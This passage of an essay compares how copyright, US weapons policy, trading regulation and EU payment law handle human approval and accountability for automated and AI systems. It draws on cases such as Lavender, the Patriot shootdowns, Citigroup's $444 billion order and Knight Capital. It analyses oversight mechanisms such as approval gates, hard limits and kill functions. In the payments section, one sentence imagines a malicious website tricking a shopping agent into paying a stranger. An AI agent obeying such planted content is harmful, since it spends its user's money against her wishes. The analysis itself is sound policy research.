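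In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen points out that the picture "literally won a state art competition". The Copyright Office replies that it never questioned the picture's creativity, only how much of it came from Allen. Allen made his contribution harder to judge by refusing to disclose his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

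The government has the better argument about the picture as a whole, because Allen claimed all of it and doesn't say that his prompts specified every visual element. But the government overstates the point in its brief by saying that he could only accept or reject an entire image at each stage. According to the same brief, the variations resembled the image he had picked in style and composition, so some of his choices carried forward. This is weak evidence that he controlled the details, but it is stronger than 624 unrelated random attempts would be.

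The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that the case was still undecided on July 7, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. Even if Allen wins, the Copyright Office might only have to reconsider his application. The government also says the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture in plain English, so the ruling may not settle how the test applies to current tools.

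### A more generous ruling in Beijing

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*, an infringement case over an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion. The court also began from the premise that copyright requires a human author, but it found that the user was the author. According to the Copyright Office's summary of the judgment, the court accepted his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments as proof of "intellectual achievements" and of his personal expression.

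The Beijing court accepted the working process as proof of authorship, while the US Copyright Office asks which parts of the finished picture a human determined. The same prompt history could therefore be enough to prove authorship in Beijing but not in the United States. The Beijing ruling is not binding precedent, so other Chinese courts may require different evidence. Japanese guidelines list similar evidence, including the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the user's selection among outputs and any later human changes.

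British law goes further and protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. The rights last 50 years and belong to whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work. The rule predates generative AI, and it is unclear how it applies to today's systems. If it covers their output, a British firm could keep a form of copyright without any human editing.

### Records and editing stages

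These rules give people who want to own AI-assisted work a reason to keep evidence of what they did. Romano Law advises businesses and creators to save their prompts, their revisions, and records of how they selected, arranged and edited the outputs. An illustrator could also keep the untouched output, do her own editing as a separate stage, and label which parts are hers. She would then have images from before and after her edits, which is what the Office asked Allen to provide for his work.

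She could also save the seed, the number that sets an image's random starting point. In Midjourney, the same prompt and seed give nearly identical pictures, so an investigator could change one phrase and see what it had contributed. This kind of replay could soften Chiodo and colleagues' trade-off, though it does not always reproduce an image perfectly. The records would make the process more legible and show who contributed which expression, but they would not show whether anyone checked the result for harm.

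The application requires much less. According to the Copyright Office, a brief description such as "new artwork" can be enough to identify the human part, and applicants don't have to list their tools or the exact proportions. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. The risk arises if there is a lawsuit. A registration certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but in 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material.

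The evidence that copyright has changed how AI tools are built is weaker. Romano Law's advice shows what records one law firm wants its readers to keep, but it doesn't show that any toolmaker has changed a product. Midjourney's regional editing would help a user claim authorship, and so would ChatGPT's "canvas", which lets users edit text or code alongside the model. But people would want both features even if copyright didn't exist. Showing that copyright influenced a tool's design would require more direct evidence, such as a product announcement or company policy that gives ownership as the reason for a change.

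### Ownership and safety in software

Software is the clearest example of how steps that secure ownership may not improve safety. In a 1989 case, an appeals court held that a woman who told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data was not its author, because she wrote none of the code. The Copyright Office uses this case against Allen, and the same reasoning would apply to someone who describes an app to a coding agent. A company that wants to own its code therefore has a reason to have programmers write or rework parts of it.

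Suppose an agent writes a booking system that lets any customer see another customer's records by changing a number in the web address. A programmer spends an afternoon reorganising the code and rewriting the comments. She may have added enough original expression for the company to own her changes, but the security hole remains. An automated test that logs in as one customer and requests another's records could find the hole in seconds, and the repair might be a single line whose function largely determines its wording. The test and the repair would make the system much safer but add almost nothing to the ownership claim.

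The programmer might notice the hole while editing, so her work may make the code somewhat safer. But her copyright doesn't depend on whether she notices it, and an edit can be original even if it introduces a bug.

Copyright law allows the company to do both the editing and the testing. The ownership rule makes the software less safe only if the editing introduces errors or takes time and money away from testing. The rule probably has little influence on a company that runs its code on its own servers and keeps it secret, because rivals can't easily copy code they can't see. A company that sells its source code has more to lose if it doesn't own the copyright.

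Copyright also gives companies little reason to add approval steps. Approving an agent's commands one by one would not make anyone the author of the code, and a retailer's refund agent produces nothing the retailer would want to own.

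## Weapons policy: human judgment over the use of force

The main American rule on weapons is looser than a requirement that a person approve each action, although weapons are where one would most expect that requirement, because the action may kill someone. Politicians often talk as if the stricter requirement applied. President Trump told *Time* magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

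### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive, first issued in 2012, is department policy, not a statute.

The directive does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the word vague in the updated text. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been a significant step. The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

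The directive calls a weapon *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, but nobody has to approve each shot. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the timing of the shots to the weapon, though selecting "tanks of this model" would be too broad.

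The Pentagon allows both kinds, and both must pass tests under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Testers check that the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it stops or requests more input from the operator. Software changes require further tests. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It does not aim for zero mistakes, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

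Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A newer legal provision, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell Congress about any such waiver and the reason for it.

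An outsider with access to the files could therefore name the officials who approved the weapon, the commander who authorised its use and the operator who switched it on, but none of them had to approve the shot that went wrong.

### Less scrutiny for weapons with an approver

The policy exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts autonomous systems that defend a base, vehicle or ship against objects such as incoming missiles, provided that an operator supervises the system and can stop it.

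The first exemption gives a weapons programme a reason to keep a person selecting the targets, because a programme that does so avoids two rounds of approval at the top of the Pentagon. Some programmes seem to use it. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously, and that only policy prevents them from doing so. This is better evidence for the building link than anything in copyright, since the rule rewards having a person make the selection. But it shows a restriction on how soldiers may use a weapon, not a change in how engineers built it. Commanders might also want to choose the targets themselves regardless of the directive.

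It is hard to tell how much the review deters anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had the features that trigger a review, possibly because developers avoided them, or the programmes that did had received waivers. The public record has improved little since then. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not say which weapons it had reviewed, despite a reporter's repeated questions.

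Targeting software may fall outside the directive. The directive covers functions that cue targets to a weapon's operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that gives an analyst a list of buildings to consider is arguably not a weapon. The House Armed Services Committee wants to close this gap by extending the directive to mission planning. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

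American policy doesn't require a human approval step, but reviewers examine some systems less closely if they have one. This is sensible if the person approving catches the errors the reviewers would otherwise have looked for.

### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December.

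According to a summary by the Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders at every level remain personally accountable under the memorandum. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried update could endanger American and allied troops if it compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Accountability is easier to preserve than judgment, because an update could do both of these things and still hold a commander responsible for every attack.

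*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes more specific rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed. They would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and require ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Both would help investigators find out why a system made a mistake, which a log of approvals cannot do. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the office that oversees operational testing, and Liang thought the bill's path through Congress was uncertain.

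Some of the pressure for human control has come from an AI supplier. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those limits in February 2026.

### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons under limits on the type of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in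 time.

The Red Cross's position is stricter than the American directive, which doesn't ban targeting people. But for weapons aimed at objects, the Red Cross doesn't demand a person's approval for each shot either. It relies mainly on limits a commander sets beforehand and on someone who can intervene.

Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several competing standards, including a joint statement that 42 governments made to the expert group in September 2025. Britain, for instance, asks for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility". In November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start developing rules. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules binding.

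The drafters could still choose a rule that requires a human decision for each target. That rule would not restrict software that proposes targets for people to approve, because such software already complies.

### Two designs

Suppose an army uses a program that combines phone records, drone footage and informants' reports to propose buildings to bomb. An analyst accepts or rejects each proposal, and a commander then authorises the strike. Afterwards, an investigator can name the analyst and the commander for each building. An error can be caught by someone testing the program, by the analyst looking at the evidence, or by a pilot who sees children in the yard. How much the analyst contributes depends on how long she has and what she can see besides the program's conclusion.

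Suppose a warship carries a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The captain switches it on for the two hours the ship will spend in a dangerous strait, and limits it to one side of the ship and to objects that approach above a certain speed. An investigator can name the captain who set these limits, the operator who was supervising and the officials who approved the gun, but nobody chose the particular object it hit. Engineers can catch errors in testing, the captain can catch them by comparing his limits with the flight plans of friendly aircraft, and aircraft can identify themselves by radio signal. The operator may have a few seconds to stop the gun, and can certainly stop it before it fires at something else.

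Both designs can be legible if the ship records the captain's settings. The records identify a person responsible for the gun's limits and a person responsible for each bombing target. Under Baum and Laux's proposed test, the analyst is a gate and the gun's operator is a switch.

The error rates of the gun and the bombing program are not directly comparable, because the two systems do different jobs. A gun that waited for approval might let a missile through, and the captain's three settings could not distinguish a barracks from a school. A fair evaluation would compare the bombing program with another way of choosing buildings, such as a slower check by two analysts who start from the raw evidence, and the gun with a version that requires approval before firing.

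### Twenty seconds

The best-known reports of rubber-stamping in war concern Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

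The officers said they mainly checked whether the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in the relevant roles, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the system had the wrong person. But this check could not detect when the target was a civilian man whose phone habits resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It added that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the officers are anonymous and the records are secret, though the account is harder to dismiss because it comes from six sources rather than one.

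If the officers are right, lack of time does not fully explain the short checks. The officer quoted above said he handled dozens of targets a day, and fifty 20-second checks take less than 17 minutes. He may have had much else to do, but he was not responding to an incoming missile, and the army could have allowed more time. By the same account, the army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then approved its wide use. Accepting that error rate was a far more consequential decision than any made by an officer checking targets.

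Even a 20-second check catches a few mistakes, so removing it would not have saved anyone. The Lavender case therefore supports a narrower criticism, that an approval step can make a dangerous system look controlled. The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. By the officers' account, Lavender formally had a supporting role.

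### The Patriot deaths

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The Patriot classified it as a radar-homing missile, and the Patriot's crew fired in what they thought was self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal was also not working, probably because of a power failure, and the battery lacked some of the equipment it needed to communicate with the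 rest of the force. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Ten days later, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after mistaking his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the events in his book *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending an attack, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

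In the first case a person decided to fire, while in the second the machine fired without anyone deciding to attack. The same kind of misclassification led to both firings. The crew's approval did not stop the error in March because the army's training had encouraged automation bias by teaching them to accept the system's output.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also criticised the identification equipment. Better equipment might have prevented both shootdowns without changing who made the decision.

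These findings do not consistently favour one design. The board wanted people to do more, which counts against the idea that human control makes such systems less safe. But it did not think that asking the same crews to press a button, with the same displays and training, would be enough.

### Newer cases

In a more recent case, in December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an enemy missile, then fired at a second F/A-18. Both airmen in the first jet survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him, and pointed to failures in training and in the support his crew gave him. The decision was easy to attribute to the captain, but that did not protect the aircrews. However, the case does not show that human decision-making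 made the ship more dangerous, because we don't know how an automatic system would have treated the same radar tracks.

There is little recent evidence on AI targeting. In early 2026, an American official said the military might use generative AI to rank targets and recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the results, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). The Pentagon was then investigating a strike on an Iranian school. The official described a possible use of AI and did not say that such a system had picked the school, so the strike is not yet evidence about how well people vet AI-ranked targets.

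Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI might propose targets faster than people can authenticate them. If a program produces ten times as many targets and the army employs the same number of analysts, each target gets a tenth of the attention, even though a named person is still responsible for each one.

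### Why one might require a person anyway

A person can refuse to use force that the law may permit. In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls being with a sniper team in the Afghan mountains in 2004, watching for Taliban fighters. A girl of about five or six walked around the team with some goats, and the soldiers realised that she was reporting their position by radio. Nobody suggested shooting her, though Scharre thinks the laws of war might have allowed it because she was scouting for the enemy. A machine that fired at every lawful target would have killed her.

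A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but only after someone saw that it was needed. The law also relies on soldiers' duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, and a weapon cannot have such a duty. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse. These arguments would hold even if machines hit the wrong target slightly less often than people do.

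People in combat also do terrible things without software. Ramos (2026), who served in a Ranger platoon that fought a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, and he acknowledges in the title how badly that judgment can fail. The stronger objection is that being able to refuse does little good unless the person knows enough to want to. The officers who used Lavender could reject any target, but they said they had almost no information that would give them a reason to do so.

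People can also notice that the situation has changed. Suppose a commander allows a weapon to attack tanks in a valley for six hours. After two hours, refugees fill the road, or the tank crews climb out with their hands up. The weapon is still within its limits of place, time and target type, so the directive's requirement to stop when it cannot keep to them would not stop it. Someone watching would see at once that the permission no longer made sense. She would need a working video link and a way to stop the weapon, but she wouldn't need to approve every shot. Shorter time limits would also help, since less can change in 20 minutes than in six hours.

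Delay can be valuable in itself. A senator quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* argues that taking people out of the process makes it easier to kill and to go to war. The Tornado crew might have lived if the Patriot crew had waited, but waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real. A pause before a planned strike gives new intelligence time to arrive. Officers working through a list of buildings usually have another hour to spare, unlike a ship's crew with a missile seconds away.

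## Financial regulation: named managers, trading limits and payment consent

A trading program can send thousands of orders in a second, so a rule requiring a person to approve each one would end automated trading. Regulators still want somebody to answer for what the program does. In securities trading, they mostly ask firms to name the people in charge and to build limits that the program cannot exceed. For payments, European law instead ties the customer's approval to the individual payment.

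### Answerable for an area of business

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm must name the senior person responsible for each main part of its business. The regime took effect for banks in 2016, in response to the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. It is enforced by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of banks and the largest investment firms. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules.

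The manager doesn't have to approve transactions. The regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally, as the consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* A bank's head of refunds could probably meet her duty by testing the refund agent, setting its limits, reading the weekly figures and switching it off if they looked wrong. She would still be accountable for how she managed refunds she never saw. She might fail to meet that duty if she approved 300 refunds a day but never asked why so many bad ones reached her.

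The best-known technology case fits this reading. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed so badly that many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the main supplier was ready. Approving each customer's transfer by hand would not have made up for that poor preparation.

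Regulators intend to keep this approach for AI agents. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which AI will "execute decisions within agreed parameters". According to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Senior Managers Regime will stay unchanged. But the firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice before the end of 2026. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, notes the review's prediction that the regime will come under growing pressure as AI starts to act for firms and consumers.

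The weak point is the phrase "reasonable steps". Until the FCA explains what it means for an agent, a nervous manager could add an approval step just to have something to show an investigator. That would be an example of the building link, even though the law doesn't require the step. The worry is plausible, but there is little evidence that firms are doing this, and the regulators' record in trading suggests that they would give little weight to a log of approval clicks.

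### Limits set in advance

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which made automatic limits compulsory for brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar market. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders of abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker has to review the controls every year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply but does not have to sign for individual trades.

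The EU's counterpart is RTS 6, a set of technical standards adopted by the European Commission (2016) and in force since January 2018. Before a firm uses a new trading algorithm, a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must record who made and who approved each important change to the software. Automatic limits apply to the price, value and volume of the algorithm's orders and to the number of messages it sends. If the algorithm repeats a strategy too many times, the system must switch the algorithm off until a designated employee turns it back on.

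RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. For this, the firm must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It can therefore trace every order to somebody, even if nobody reviewed it before it went out.

People still approve individual orders in one case, when a firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, for example because a client really does want to sell that much. RTS 6 allows such orders only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The approver therefore sees a few unusual cases, which somebody outside the trading desk has already checked.

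Some trading firms require a trader to authorise a computer's orders before they go out. In February 2026 the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, told national regulators that the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to these firms, because the computer has chosen the price, timing or quantity (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). The Pentagon takes the opposite approach and exempts a weapon from senior review if a person selects its targets.

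RTS 6 does not apply if software only points out an opportunity and a trader then decides everything about the order and places it without an algorithm. A bank could therefore avoid the rules by using an AI agent as an adviser and having employees type in its suggestions. But ESMA expects even these firms to have some protection against mistaken orders, and few would want to trade so slowly.

ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it is unusually precise about what counts as a limit. Firms must have "hard blocks", which the trader cannot override. They may add "soft blocks", which warn the trader but let the order through if the trader insists. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some action from the trader, such as retyping the order. It also wants firms to take trading signals produced by generative AI into account when they set their limits. Hard blocks suit that task well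 because they work the same way whether a language model or a human produced the bad order.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's main trading company in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

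According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader then checked the size of the order in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down and the software had filled in a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft. A soft block on the total value of the order was at the bottom of the list, and it did not give the total because of the missing price. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without reading the whole list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that displayed the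 value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected more, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended more once selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
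| Nothing automatic stopped the rest before the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. The algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which limited the amount sold by then. A broad index of European shares fell by about 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Of the two teams that should have been watching, the first was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and told nobody about them, although it phoned around the firm to ask why the market was falling. The second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. This team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

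The trader caught the mistake more or less by chance. At 9:07 the trader opened a different screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded another trade. The screen should have shown that the desk stood to gain from rising prices on about $1 billion of shares, but it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing fast. The trader had earlier clicked through two windows, but took only a few minutes to find the error once a screen showed its effect in a single number.

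The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total after a 30 percent discount for settling. Neither notice names the trader. In both, the regulators treat the typing error as something a firm should expect, and blame Citigroup for a pop-up that traders could dismiss without reading and for having no hard block on the total value of an order. The New York desk had had such a block since May 2013, and the London desk got one 11 days after the incident.

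This case matters to the claim because one kind of evidence for it would be a regulator accepting a signature regardless of what the signatory had examined. Citigroup could show who had approved the order, when, and after how many warnings, but the regulators gave it no credit for that. They also did not let the blame fall on the nearest person, the way it fell on the operator of the Uber car.

The case is weaker evidence of how well approval works, because it covers a failure on only one morning. The soft warnings may have stopped smaller errors on other days, but neither notice gives a figure for these.

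Citigroup's automatic limits were also weak, partly because it did not properly control changes to them. The limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. Another control suspended sales of a stock if its price moved beyond a set threshold. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent when the pandemic unsettled markets in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders using a different Citigroup system had changed a maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

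### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of August 1, 2012. It had people watching, but no automatic limit that could stop the system sending its orders to the market.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a disused program called Power Peg, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg divided a customer's order into small pieces. It originally stopped when the pieces added up to the whole order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without testing the program again. When the market opened, Power Peg received 212 customer orders and kept sending pieces of them even after they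 had been filled. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

Nobody could have reviewed those trades one by one, but Knight's staff had other chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that could block orders would have stopped the program almost immediately.

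Knight also had no plan for such an emergency. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. RTS 6, which came later, requires both the means to cancel all orders and a policy for using it. ESMA now also expects firms to check that the pieces of an order don't add up to more than the order itself, a check Power Peg failed to make.

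The case is not evidence against human review in general. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. A second technician would have had hours or days to check one installation, whereas a person approving trades would have had less than a millisecond for each.

The Knight Capital case counts against relying on signatures. The market access rule already applied to Knight, and its chief executive had signed the yearly certificate in March 2012. The chief executive didn't notice a drafting error in the certificate, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have stated that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error, and all nine believed Knight was in compliance. None of the reviews behind these signatures had considered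 what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

### How far the counterexample reaches

Securities trading is the best counterexample so far to the claim that legal demands for attributable human control make AI agents less safe. The law requires detailed records and accountable people, but those people authorise an algorithm, set its limits or run the department rather than approve each order. The law relies mainly on automatic limits to stop bad orders. Firms that follow these rules therefore have enforced checkpoints that work without human intervention, and a person is still accountable for them.

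There is some evidence that the rules change what firms build, but it has other possible explanations. Citigroup's New York desk got its hard block nine months after Knight's loss, under an American rule that required limits of this general kind. The reason for the block isn't in the notices, and any firm that had seen a rival lose $460 million in one morning might have added one without a rule. Citigroup also fixed the worst gaps within two weeks of its own incident, two years before the fines.

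The rules also failed to prevent either accident. Knight had been subject to the market access rule for about a year, and RTS 6 had applied in London for more than four years. Regulators examined trading controls across the EU in 2024. ESMA reports that most firms had them, but that their quality varied and was "not always robust".

A larger limitation is that trading errors of this kind can be detected from the size of the order. An automated check can flag $444 billion as too much without any information about why someone wanted to sell. The same check would not detect that an agent had sold a cautious pensioner a risky fund for £20,000, because the sum and price are ordinary. It would also miss market manipulation through many small orders, for which RTS 6 requires surveillance in addition to limits. Finance therefore supports hard limits more for a refund agent than for an agent that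 gives advice. Lending to individuals raises the separate question of when data protection law entitles an applicant to a human decision.

### Consent to each payment

European payment law is much closer to the kind of rule the claim depends on. Since 2019, most electronic payments in the EU have required *strong customer authentication*, which means the customer has to prove her identity in two independent ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, she must also see the amount and the payee, and her approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee.

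This requirement is awkward for an agent that shops on its own. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a pair of running shoes when the price falls below €120. She doesn't yet know the final price or the shop, so she has no specific payment to authenticate. If the agent finds the shoes at three in the morning, it has to wake her to approve the payment or wait until she is up. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the requirement poorly suited to agents that carry out several transactions for a consumer, because its drafters had human shoppers in mind.

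The rule has exceptions. Banks may skip the check for a limited number of consecutive payments of up to €30, and for payments to shops on the customer's list of trusted payees. Payment companies with low fraud rates may also skip it for some payments of up to €500 that their software rates as low-risk. A subscription usually needs authentication only at the start. An agent that reorders printer ink from one familiar shop could therefore work within the present rules, but the customer couldn't rely on it because the bank can always require a check.

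If a customer gave the agent her passcode, it could make payments without her, but that would defeat the purpose of requiring her consent. The bank's records would show that she had personally approved a payment she never saw, and an outsider would take them as proof of human control.

The requirement is a useful safeguard. It shows the customer the amount and the payee's name, the two facts she most needs, and she has reason to check them because the money is hers. If a malicious website tricked her agent into sending €1,000 to a stranger, she would see both before the money left. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card payments with strong authentication had less fraud than those without it. But the check was mainly a defence against thieves with stolen card details. It does much less against a fake shop with a plausible name, or a fraudster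 who persuades the customer to approve the payment herself.

Shopping agents will also change how often people see these requests. Someone who now approves two or three payments a week might get five requests in an evening while an agent books a train, two hotels and some museum tickets. It is unclear whether she would still read the fifth, and experience with shoppers who chose every item themselves may not be a good guide.

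### Signing in advance

Payment and technology companies are trying to obtain the customer's consent before the agent starts. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, relies on *mandates*, digital records that the customer signs with a cryptographic key so that anyone can later detect any alteration. A customer who is present at the checkout signs a "cart mandate" for the exact items and price, which is an approval step with better evidence. A customer who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, which lets the agent complete the purchase once conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline are met.

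The signature on a mandate proves what the customer authorised. The mandate's conditions can also work as hard limits if software outside the agent checks them and rejects any payment that breaks them. Software can easily check a cap of €120 that expires on Friday, but it can't easily check "good running shoes in my size". The agent could spend €90 on a counterfeit pair from a shop that opened last week without breaking any numerical limit.

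In that case the mandate could even hurt the customer. The bank would have cryptographic proof that she had told the agent to buy shoes for up to €120, and might use it to refuse a refund. Her signature would then protect everyone else in the chain and leave her in something like the moral crumple zone. American Express, by contrast, launched an agent scheme in April 2026 that includes purchase protection, which The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists as the first offered by a card network for agents. If such protection pays out for an agent's mistakes, the customer has less need to prove exactly what she meant.

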